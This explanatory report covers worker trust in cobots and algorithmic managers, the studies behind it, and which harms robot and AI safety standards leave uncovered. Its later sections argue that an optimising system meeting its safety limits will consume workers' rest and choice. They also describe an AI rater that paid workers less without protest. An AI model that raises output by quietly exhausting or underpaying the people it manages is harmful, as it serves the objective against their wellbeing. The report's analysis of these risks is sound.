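Workers tend to accept software that assigns tasks more readily than software that rates their performance, and they care what the employer plans to do with the ratings. Trust can also harm them. People who check a reliable robot's work may miss its mistakes without noticing that their attention has slipped, and people who think a program is fair may work faster or accept lower pay. Workers who don't see these effects as harms won't report them as such in a questionnaire.

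### Motion, decisions and purpose

The gearbox worker has to trust the robot's motion, because the arm must hold the housing still while they drive in a screw. The warehouse picker has to trust the program's decisions, for instance that it allowed for heavy items when setting the target. Both also have to trust the employer's reasons for logging their times, which might be to find badly stocked shelves or people to dismiss. A worker can have one kind of trust without another. For example, the gearbox worker may reach under the arm without hesitation and still suspect that management is timing the cycle to shorten it.

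Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. A picker with no time to check the scanner's route relies on it whether or not they trust it. Lee and See also argue that people base their trust on a system's performance (how well it works), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why it is there).

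Workers can judge a machine's performance well from experience, at least when it comes to how it moves. After a few hundred handovers, the gearbox worker knows roughly what the arm will do. The picker learns less about the program's decisions, because they rarely find out whether another route would have been quicker. Workers learn almost nothing about the employer's purpose from watching the machine.

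Workers may also be right to distrust an employer. If a worker expects the engineer to shorten the cycle and the engineer does, the worker judged correctly, and the harm comes from the shorter cycle. Persuading the worker to trust the employer more would have made matters worse.

### Too little trust and too much

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a machine and how reliable it is. Lee and See's examples show that people can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

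Too little trust in a cobot makes more work for the worker. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) lists redundant oversight and disengagement among its effects. A worker who keeps watching the arm and rechecks every part takes on extra mental demand for no benefit. Too much trust may lead the worker to leave a hand in the wrong place, or to pass a faulty part and take the blame for it.

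Knowing how often a machine is right isn't enough to avoid these costs. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed this with an online game set on an assembly line. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI assistant called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also ignore the advice and get the right answer by another method, which earned nothing. The average earnings per object were therefore:

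always accept = 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents

never accept = 0 cents

accept only when Marvin is right = 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents

To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares, because they could earn nothing by knowing only that it was right 80% of the time.

### Checking a robot's work

A factory machine may be right so often that people get little practice catching its errors. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others believed they were double-checking a robot arm that had already marked the defects it found in red, but the arm only appeared to inspect the boards and the researchers supplied the marks. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the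 mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they looked at and for how long.

The robot marked the first 240 pictures without error but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot. Yet both groups searched around 90% of each board and spent about the same time on it. Both also said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw.

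The result is plausible but not conclusive. Judging by the reported test score, the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. People working alone had also had more practice. They had already found dozens of unmarked defects, whereas the others had encountered none until the robot failed. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the others' weaker search skills.

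Relying on the robot still made sense for the employer. If participants left its correct marks in place, they finished the last block with about 22 of the 24 defects marked, while a person working alone would typically have found 19. But an inspector in a real plant might have to answer for the two missed defects without feeling they had been careless.

One remedy would be to hide the robot's marks until the person has finished searching. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with pairs of people. Second inspectors who saw their partner's marks searched for less time than first inspectors, but those who couldn't see the marks showed no sign of reduced effort. However, the second inspectors who saw the marks found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, so a shorter search isn't always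 worse. Hiding the marks also means the person has to search every board in full, which adds pressure if the production engineer doesn't allow time for it.

### When the machine keeps learning

Trust is harder to calibrate when a machine keeps learning, because what people know about it can go out of date. In the game with Marvin, players labelled 150 objects, and halfway through, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Scores improved when the update introduced no new errors. When Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously got right, players did worse than if it had never been updated, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

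The game's payments show how an improvement can do this. Suppose a player has learned exactly where the old Marvin fails and accepts its advice on the other 80% of objects. After the update, Marvin is wrong on only 15% of objects, but all of them are ones the player trusts:

earnings per object = 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

The player earned 3.2 cents per object with the less accurate assistant.

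Retraining can easily shift errors in this way. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions were better overall but repeated only 40% to 76% of the old versions' correct predictions. Few employers would retrain a system on 25 times as much data at once, so a typical update may be less disruptive. Developers can penalise new errors during training, but this usually makes the system somewhat less accurate.

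The gearbox worker could face the same problem with motion. Suppose the arm has always paused before turning, and the worker uses that pause to pull their hand back. If the software learns to shorten the pause, that habit is no longer safe or comfortable, even if the arm stays within its force limits. The players found out after every object whether Marvin had been right, but a picker seldom gets such feedback.

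Even with feedback, people may be slow to revise their opinion of a machine. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI advice on grammar, travel and images. After each task, they saw whether the AI had been right and used a slider to rate how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change. People may not have been learning, or they may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider.

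Little evidence comes from robots that actually change. According to *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, many studies have used robots that were scripted, simulated or controlled by a hidden person. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) finds that most studies in construction treat trust as fixed.

### When an algorithm hands out the work

The best evidence that workers can prefer an algorithm to a manager comes from a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022, *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*). Half the pickers scanned a bar code to receive each list of items, apparently from an algorithm. The other half got their lists from a person who, according to Olin Blog, secretly followed the same algorithm. The groups therefore differed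 in who seemed to assign the work, but not in the rule for assigning it.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that pickers who believed an algorithm set their load were 17.9% more productive on average, or 15.6% after adjusting for factors such as workload and time of day. They also rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference. The productivity gain was largest among pickers who said they were particularly sensitive to fairness. In Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai attributes the gain to the belief that the algorithm was fair, whether or not it divided the work more fairly. This is a reasonable interpretation, because a picker who gets three heavy lists in a row from a person may suspect favouritism.

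The experiment had only 50 workers, though a second one with different workers gave similar results. Pickers had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table, so having a person hand them out was also new. Because no group kept using the pile, the experiment can't show whether the algorithm made people faster or the manager made them slower.

The gain may not have been good for the pickers. The warehouse paid them by the hour, so if their wage stayed the same, picking 17.9% faster meant earning about 15% less per item. They may have been happy to do it, and a fair process has value in itself. But if the faster picking took more effort, the employer's higher productivity was also work intensification for the pickers.

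### When an algorithm rates the worker

Workers seem to react less favorably when an algorithm evaluates them. In a field experiment, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, found that AI-generated feedback can make employees more productive, but that telling them it comes from AI can make them less productive. Workers at Alibaba, by contrast, were more productive when they believed an algorithm was in charge.

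*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compares monitoring by AI with monitoring by a person. In two of its four experiments, participants at a university thought up ideas for a theme park during a video call, while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them and told them to produce more ideas. In the better-controlled of the two, where both observers sent the message in writing, people monitored by the supposed AI felt less autonomous. When they later worked alone, they produced an average of 6.2 ideas, compared with 7.7 among those the assistant had monitored. About 12% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, while nobody in the other group did.

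The employer's purpose made at least as much difference as the type of observer. In another of the experiments, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person analysed their calls. They rated how autonomous they would feel on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Stated purpose of the monitoring | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| To help the worker improve | 3.18 | 3.03 (difference not significant) |

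Under the algorithm, changing the purpose from evaluation to improvement raised the score by 0.69, about twice the gap between the algorithm and the person. But these participants had no reason to doubt the stated purpose. In a real call centre, a promise to use recordings only for coaching would probably stop working the first time a recording was used in a disciplinary meeting.

Evaluation by algorithm may also harm relations between colleagues. In *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (2023), Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues report five studies with 3,153 people, in which those under algorithmic management were less inclined to help others. In *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024), they describe paying about 1,000 gig workers to write slogans for a van-rental company, with either an algorithm or a person guiding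 and evaluating them. When asked afterwards to give advice to other workers, those under the algorithm gave about 20% less, and their advice was worse, although their slogans were about as good.

Granulo and colleagues think algorithmic management leads people to see others more as objects. In another experiment with imagined workplaces, people were less willing to help when an algorithm evaluated performance, but not when it planned schedules. Adding a human manager who used the algorithm did not remove the effect. In their survey of transport and logistics workers, the effect was weaker among those who had regular contact with colleagues.

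Gig workers advising strangers have little reason to expect help in return, so the 20% figure may not apply to a permanent warehouse crew. If something similar happens there, workers would get less support from colleagues, which is one of the main job resources. Individual targets already discourage pickers from stopping to help, and this experiment suggests that people may help less even without such targets.

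### A pay cut with little protest

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, studied what happens when an AI manager pays less than a human one. They built a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 players tried to make an iron pickaxe in each of three 10-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. The manager was another player, a player with advice from an AI, or one of two AI programs. One program followed rules people had defined for judging progress, and the other had learned from ratings by people who watched videos of the game.

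| Who did the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers themselves, beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | would have been 28 cents |
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human manager with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI with rules | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The AI with rules paid about 40% less than the human manager, but workers rated its evaluations as equally fair on average and did not become significantly less motivated. The AI trained on ratings paid about 60% less, and workers found its evaluations less fair and became less motivated. Under the human manager, workers who were rated lower than they had rated themselves felt much less fairly treated than workers whose two ratings matched. Under the AI with rules, this gap was less than half as large.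 Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a program, and warn of "silent exploitation".

The warning is fair, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The AI with rules reduced motivation by an estimated 0.07, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.05. The harsher AI reduced it by 0.14, which is within that range, so the experiment can't rule out that both programs discouraged people equally.

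Workers may also have had little idea that they were losing money. They could not talk to each other, so they could not compare their pay with that of people under a human manager. Most had called themselves intermediate, and the AI with rules mostly gave them that rating. Part of the pay cut came from replacing generous human managers, who rated more people as advanced than had claimed to be. Workers who thought themselves advanced had the best reason to complain, because the AI gave almost nobody that rating. Employees in a real workplace could compare payslips, so the calm might not last beyond a 40-minute experiment.

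### What people do not report

A fairness survey in the Minecraft workplace would have shown no problem with the AI that had rules, but the payment records showed the loss. Similarly, the circuit-board inspectors' answers did not reveal that they were missing more defects. The researchers found both problems only because they measured something besides what people said.

People may not report a harm because they have come to accept it or have nothing to compare it with. A picker who has only ever worked with a scanner may think a shift without pauses is normal. Others know something is wrong but keep quiet. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, point out that workers with insecure jobs may exaggerate their satisfaction if they think their employer is monitoring their answers.

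Self-reports can also exaggerate the harm a machine does. In a survey of 488 people in the UK, the same researchers found that 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. But when 504 online workers did a paid task under either an algorithm or a human, the two groups did not differ significantly in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. The survey answers may have been more negative because people are poor at predicting how they will feel and most news stories about AI managers are negative. But the task was a short personality test, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of working under an algorithm for years.

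Workers may also feel real distress but attribute it to the wrong cause. Someone who fears losing their job to a robot might rate its movements as stressful. Some students in the theme-park experiments complained that the AI had misjudged them, but there was no AI, and the researchers had planned the same criticism for everyone. The students' annoyance was real, and it came at least partly from their beliefs about the observer.

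Discounting workers' answers whenever they are inconvenient would be a mistake. If contentment means that workers have accepted a harm and complaints mean that they are suffering, no answer could count in a machine's favour. An employer who dismisses every complaint as fear of new technology makes the opposite error.

How much weight to give workers' answers depends on the harm. Pay, pace, breaks and injuries leave records, so researchers can check whether conditions have worsened even if nobody objects. Stress and autonomy are partly matters of experience, so the worker's own account is hard to replace. Heart-rate data can't prove that someone who says they feel fine is wrong, but the data may be a reason to ask again, anonymously and with more specific questions. Asking how often someone skipped a break last week, for example, is less likely to draw an answer shaped by habit or loyalty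 than asking whether they are satisfied with their job.

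## Which harms do robot safety standards and AI behaviour rules cover?

Robot safety standards set measurable limits for collisions, but not for stress or the pace of work. Under the general machinery standard and EU law, designers should reduce stress and avoid making people keep up with a machine, but neither sets a limit that an inspector could check. Google DeepMind's safety tests for robots deal mostly with physical injury. ISO 45003 does identify pace, autonomy and monitoring as hazards, but it is guidance for employers, not machine designers.

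### What counts as harm

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, write many of the world's technical standards. Their guide for committees that draft safety standards is *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51. The 1999 edition defined harm to people as "physical injury or damage to the health of people", according to *harm* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia. The 2014 edition dropped the word "physical". Both versions appear in *Harm*, a glossary entry from IADC, an oil-drilling association. A note in BSI's *Safety aspects*, the British edition, adds that safety can include long-term health consequences. A committee following Guide 51 could therefore count depression caused by a machine as harm.

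ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, still defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health". Both the 2010 edition, which remains in force, and a draft revision by ISO (2025) use this wording. Read literally, "physical" describes only the injury, so mental illness would count as damage to health, but a designer could easily take the whole phrase to mean bodily harm. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that national standards bodies voted the draft down, so the wording may still change. The next draft was open for comment until September 2026, according to the German standards body's page, DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026).

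Under either definition, stress probably counts as harm only if it damages someone's health. ISO 12100 also defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is, so to assess the gearbox cell fully, a designer would have to estimate how likely a 50-second cycle is to make someone ill, and how ill. Accident records help designers make such estimates for crushed fingers, but the evidence on exhaustion is much too rough to give a figure for one workstation.

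The standard does not cover the warehouse picker at all. ISO counts something as a machine only if it has a drive system and at least one moving part, and a program that assigns tasks has neither.

### How far away the arm must stay

Robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition incorporated the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people. *Working safely with collaborative robots* (Amin, Cockburn and colleagues, 2021), a review for the New South Wales government, describes four safeguards from the earlier standards. The robot can stop whenever a person enters the shared space, or the person can guide its arm by hand. When both need to work there at the same time, designers mainly rely on keeping a distance between them or limiting the robot's force.

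With the first of these, speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot slows or stops before they get too close. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the minimum distance as a sum:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- **Sh** is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes. Designers usually assume a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.
- **Sr** is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
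- **Ss** is how far it moves while braking.
- **C** is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- **Zd** and **Zr** allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose an arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds. The worker could walk 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds, while the arm moves 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres during it. With 0.20 metres added for reach and 0.06 for measurement errors, the minimum distance between them is 1.15 metres. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes just as hard, the minimum falls to about 0.75 metres.

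Every term concerns whether the arm can stop in time. A worker 1.15 metres away could be safe from a collision and still tense, because a robot frightened people at 1 metre in an experiment by Arai and colleagues.

### How hard the arm may hit

Distance can't protect the gearbox worker, so the designer has to limit force and pressure instead to make sure that contact does not cause injury. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for 29 points on the body, including these:

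| Body region | Force if the arm traps it | Pressure if the arm traps it | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | no contact allowed |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | twice the limits |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | twice the limits |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | twice the limits |

(A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.)

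Limits for brief impacts are higher because the person can recoil. Designers can convert them into a maximum speed by treating the body part as a spring:

maximum speed = F ÷ √(μ × k)

F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. μ combines the mass of the body part with the robot's effective mass, which is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. An arm that has 20 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 2-kilogram housing has an effective mass of 12 kilograms. With the specification's values, its speed limit is about 1.35 metres per second for hitting a hand and 0.58 for hitting the chest. The pressure limit may require a lower speed if the contact area is small.

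The arm could therefore move at 1 metre per second where it can reach only the worker's hands. In the experiment by Gervasi and colleagues, people's skin conductance was higher at that speed.

The pressure limits are based partly on what people feel. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on the 29 points in 100 healthy adults until they reported pain. A standard can evidently set a numerical limit based on a subjective experience. But it is easier to set one for pain from a probe than for stress, because the pain starts at once and has an obvious cause.

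Whether an arm meets these limits depends on what it holds and where it moves. For this reason, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 applies the word "collaborative" to the application, not the robot. One cobot user told Amin and colleagues about fixing a drill to the arm with plastic zip ties, with no way to turn the drill off immediately if something went wrong, and a gentle arm would do little to protect a worker from that drill.

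### Where the standards mention stress

ISO/TS 15066, the robot specification, tells designers to consider stress, fatigue and loss of concentration that working with the robot may cause, but it sets no limit for any of them.

The draft of ISO 12100 is more detailed. It lists mental overload, mental underload and repetitive activity among its examples of ergonomic hazards, and stress and fatigue among the possible consequences. Designers must take ergonomics into account to reduce psychological stress, and one point for their attention fits the gearbox cell almost exactly: "Avoid linking the operator's working rhythm to an automatic succession of cycles." The draft was rejected, but a published technical report by ISO (2016) contains the same advice.

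The draft gives no way to check whether a designer has done enough about mental workload. In contrast, standard test methods let manufacturers measure how loud a machine is, and buyers can compare the figures. The draft refers designers to the ISO 10075 series on mental workload, but only as further information, so they can comply with ISO 12100 without following it. The series' design standard, in BSI's *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload*, includes robots, autonomous systems, and both overload and underload in its scope, but it offers only guidance.

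The draft also covers stress as a cause of accidents. Designers have to foresee that operators may behave unexpectedly because of psychological stress or pressure to keep the machine running. A designer could respond with a better guard, which would protect the worker's hand but not reduce the stress.

### The EU's machinery law

EU law is stricter, at least on paper. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires designers to eliminate the operator's physical and psychological stress or reduce it "to the minimum possible". The principles they must follow include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate" and "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The second principle is about operators having to watch machines, not employers watching operators.

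The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as a 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies. It already contains the phrase about work rate, but machine-paced work evidently continues in the EU.

New wording in the section on moving parts requires manufacturers to adapt their protection to "the psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machinery", as well as to the risk of contact. Where relevant, a machine designed to change its own behaviour must now also communicate to operators what it is going to do, and why, in a way they can understand.

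These duties are mandatory, but they are hard to enforce without figures. If the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible. An inspector can measure whether an arm presses with more than 140 newtons, but would have to argue about what else the machine could have done to show that a 50-second cycle causes more than the minimum possible stress. Technical standards can supply figures. Under the older directive, the European Commission has listed ten standards that help manufacturers account for the operator's body dimensions and five that help them account for strength.

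Timing is another difficulty. The stress requirement covers the conditions of use that the manufacturer intended, but an employer may shorten the cycle years later. That counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it makes the machine dangerous enough to need significant new protection. A cut of ten seconds probably would not qualify. (Employers have duties of their own under other laws.)

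Machines that learn get more attention. Manufacturers must assess hazards that could arise as a machine changes its behaviour in ways they intended, and they must prevent learned changes that could lead to a hazardous situation. If the gearbox arm learns to bring parts sooner, it could exhaust the worker. Whether an assessor treats that as hazardous depends on whether they count exhaustion as damage to health, which the definition of harm leaves unclear.

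The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. The requirements concern AI that performs a safety function, such as detecting people near a machine. They would probably not cover software that only decides how soon a robot arm brings the next part.

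### What researchers have looked for

The standards' emphasis on collisions matches that of much of the research. Amin and colleagues reviewed 114 academic papers and 24 other documents and interviewed 15 people in the Australian cobot industry. Their catalogue has 13 risks:

| Type | Risks | Interview passages tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | collisions, cyberattacks, lack of focus, loss of control over the robot's movement, debris, pinch points | 324 |
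| Psychological | mental strain, lack of trust, complicated interaction | 102 (with ergonomic risks) |
| Ethical | social environment, social impact (including fear of job loss), social acceptance, data collection | 144 |

The review has no separate entry for pace or loss of autonomy, although it lists overworked operators among the causes of psychological risk. It treats fear of job loss partly as a physical danger. A company that installs cobots told the reviewers that operators who saw the machines as a threat to their livelihood had deleted lines of code to make the robots crash into things. The review discusses this under cyberattacks, but it also names perceived job loss as the main source of stress and distrust in the interviews.

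The review's method explains some of the imbalance. The reviewers searched for papers on safety, risks, hazards and standards, which would miss a psychologist's study of job control. They interviewed only one operator in advanced manufacturing, and the participants were reluctant to discuss psychological harm. Interest in the subject is growing, however. Amin and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of academic studies on cobot safety concern mental aspects of safety.

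### Rules for robots that run on AI models

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models take instructions in ordinary language, interpret camera images and control a robot's movements. Engineers don't program each movement, so the company needs rules that also apply to situations nobody planned for. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards, layered so that one can catch what another misses. Semantic safety means common sense about consequences, such as not leaving a knife within a child's reach.

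One semantic safeguard is a robot constitution, a set of written rules that an AI model uses to judge whether an action is acceptable. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a way to write one from data instead of from abstract laws like Isaac Asimov's. AI models generate undesirable situations and summarise rules that would prevent them. The researchers then use difficult counterexamples to amend the rules automatically, which tends to make them more general.

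With this method, the rules can cover only the kinds of harm that the situations suggest. The same paper introduced a set of tests called ASIMOV. For the second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), researchers built scenarios from hospital injury reports and from physical constraints inspired by industrial robot standards. One question, quoted in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), is "What is the severity of the most likely injury after executing the action?" Hospital injury reports are a good source of examples of burns and cuts, but they are unlikely to describe someone worn out by keeping up with a robot.

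Parada (2026) announced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests whether the model that plans a robot's actions will refuse unsafe ones, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. Parada also reports that the new planning model is better at noticing people nearby and stopping the robot if they come too close, much like separation monitoring. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety.

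In these tests, a person is somebody the robot might injure or somebody who can help it. A robot would presumably not score lower for handing over housings faster than a worker could comfortably fit the screws. Answering a robot's requests for help also adds to a worker's load. If one worker looks after ten robots and each asks a question every 20 minutes, the worker is interrupted every two minutes on average.

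The pace of work will matter more as these models do more of the planning. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planning model can organise tasks and coordinate several robots. In a factory, such a model could control when parts reach the people working alongside the robots. Google DeepMind's safety approach extends a little beyond injury, since *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also includes respectful dialogue with people among its aims, but a robot that speaks respectfully can still set an exhausting pace.

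### Rules for general-purpose AI models

An employer could also use a general-purpose AI model to draw up rotas or assess staff. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how each company's models should behave. Both generally give the company that builds a product on the model more authority to instruct it than the person using the product, within limits set by the AI developer.

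Suppose a warehouse installs an assistant built on Claude to assign work and answer pickers' questions, and tells it to keep everyone at 100 items an hour. A picker who asks it for a slower shift will probably get a polite refusal. Anthropic's constitution does not let companies turn Claude against the basic interests of its users, who here are the pickers, but a demanding quota probably wouldn't count as doing so.

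A picker who appears in the model's data but never talks to it is not a user. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should still care about the wellbeing of people who are not giving it instructions, and weigh values including autonomy and freedom from undue surveillance. This would give Claude a reason to object to a punishing rota. But the constitution doesn't set a maximum pace of work, so the result depends on the model's judgement and on what the employer has told it. A model that receives only order numbers and pick rates may not detect that anyone is exhausted.

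### Guidance for employers

ISO 45003, a 2021 guide to managing psychosocial risks at work, comes closest to covering the non-physical harms. Its examples of hazards include machine pacing, time pressure, no influence over the speed or order of tasks, and the misuse of digital surveillance. These would apply to both the picker and the gearbox worker, because they come from the job, whether or not it involves a machine with moving parts.

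ISO 45003 is voluntary and contains no numerical limits. It is also addressed to the organisation that runs the workplace, so a robot manufacturer or software company can ignore it without breaching any standard for its own product.

In the table, "principle" means that a document raises the subject without giving a measurable limit.

| Document | Collision | Stress | Pace | Autonomy | Monitoring of workers |
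|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | counts as harm if it injures | counts if it damages health | no | no | no |
| ISO 12100 (2025 draft) | detailed design rules | principle | principle | no | no |
| ISO 10218:2025 and ISO/TS 15066 | measurable limits | principle | no | no | no |
| EU Machinery Regulation | legal duty | legal duty, no figure | legal duty, no figure | no | no |
| Google DeepMind's robot constitutions and ASIMOV tests | tested | no | no | no | no |
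| Anthropic's constitution | principle (avoiding harm) | principle (wellbeing) | no | principle | principle |
| ISO 45003 | no | principle | principle | principle | principle |

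## How can a machine meet its safety specification and still harm the worker?

A machine can meet its safety specification and still harm the worker if the specification leaves out pace, rest and choice. Software that raises output within the safety limits will then reduce the worker's rest and choice whenever that produces more. Sometimes this is a mistake that the employer would want to correct, but in other cases the machine is doing what the employer wants even though it harms the worker.

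### The argument in premises

A specification is the written or formal statement of what a system must pursue and what it must not do. It has two parts that matter here. The objective is the quantity that designers build or train the system to increase, and a safety constraint is a limit that the system may not cross while increasing it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system raises an objective, such as units per hour, subject to safety constraints, such as limits on contact force.
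2. The worker's pace, slack and choice depend on settings that the system controls.
3. Pace, slack and choice appear in neither the objective nor the constraints.
4. Therefore the system will use them up whenever that raises the objective.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem constrained optimisation:

choose x to maximise Q(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ Lᵢ for every i

- **x** stands for everything the system controls, such as the arm's speed, the order of tasks and the moment when each part arrives.
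- **Q(x)** is the objective, here the number of units per hour.
- **gᵢ(x)** is one of the safety quantities, such as the force of a possible collision, and i numbers them.
- **Lᵢ** is the limit for that quantity.

The worker's slack and choice also depend on x, but no symbol in the problem represents them. Suppose one setting yields 151 units an hour with a fixed order of tasks, and another yields 150 and lets the worker choose the order. If both respect the limits, the system will select the first, because it yields one more unit an hour and the worker's choice has no weight in the calculation.

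The conclusion is about what the system does, not anyone's health. Showing harm also requires evidence that losing slack and choice hurts people, and that evidence is stronger for losing choice than for losing any particular number of seconds of rest.

Many real systems fit the premises. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (Sandrini, Faroni and Pedrocchi, 2025) describes a scheduler that decides whether a person or a robot does each task and when the task starts. Its objective is to finish the last task as early as possible. Its constraints are that every task is done once, in a workable order, by a person or robot able to do it, and that neither does two tasks at the same time. A plan that kept the person busy from start to finish would satisfy all of these constraints.

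Other research systems take account of the person. *A Unified Architecture for Dynamic Role Allocation and Collaborative Task Planning* (2023) describes a system that adds a penalty when the robot works close to someone, as a proxy for stress, and lets workers reject a task. The third premise therefore has to be checked for each system. The second premise is false for an ordinary cobot that repeats a fixed program, because the cobot controls nothing. The production engineer does the optimising instead, and if the engineer looks only at output and the safety limits, the result is the same.

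### Better sensing, less rest

Suppose a worker needs 17 seconds for each unit and the cobot's cycle takes 24. The cycle is this long partly because the arm slows down whenever its sensors can't tell exactly how close the worker is. The plant then installs better collision sensing. The arm slows less often, and the cycle falls to 20 seconds. If T is the cycle time in seconds and w is the time the worker needs, then:

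units per hour = 3,600 ÷ T

slack per hour = (T − w) × 3,600 ÷ T

| | Old sensing | Better sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle (T) | 24 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Worker's time per unit (w) | 17 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Output per hour | 150 units | 180 units |
| Slack per unit | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Slack per hour | 17.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Share of the hour spent working | 71% | 85% |

Output rises by a fifth and the worker loses nearly half their slack, but the cell stays within every safety limit. A risk assessment might record an improvement, since the arm now detects people more accurately. The old pauses were a by-product of poor sensing, not designed as rest, so nobody had a reason to protect them when the sensing improved.

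The plant could have shared the gain with the worker by running a 22-second cycle, which would yield about 164 units and 13.6 minutes of slack an hour. But the objective includes only output, so a 20-second cycle scores higher. If the sensing improved further, the cycle could fall to 17 seconds, which would yield 212 units an hour and no slack. The worker would affect the calculation only then, because their speed would limit output.

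Safety measures slow robots down in practice. In a test described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), monitoring the distance to people added 11% to production time compared with no intervention. In a survey of German companies that install robots, 75% said that safety standards limit how well cobots can perform. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure and aims to recover some of the lost time.

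They worked with two cells in production at two companies. In each, a laser scanner watched a protective field in front of the robot, and the robot stopped if anyone entered it. A large field lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep setting it off. A small field causes fewer stops but may force the robot to move more slowly. A camera recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software then replayed those movements against each permissible field and chose the one with the lowest total:

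lost cycle time = time lost to stops + time lost by running below full speed

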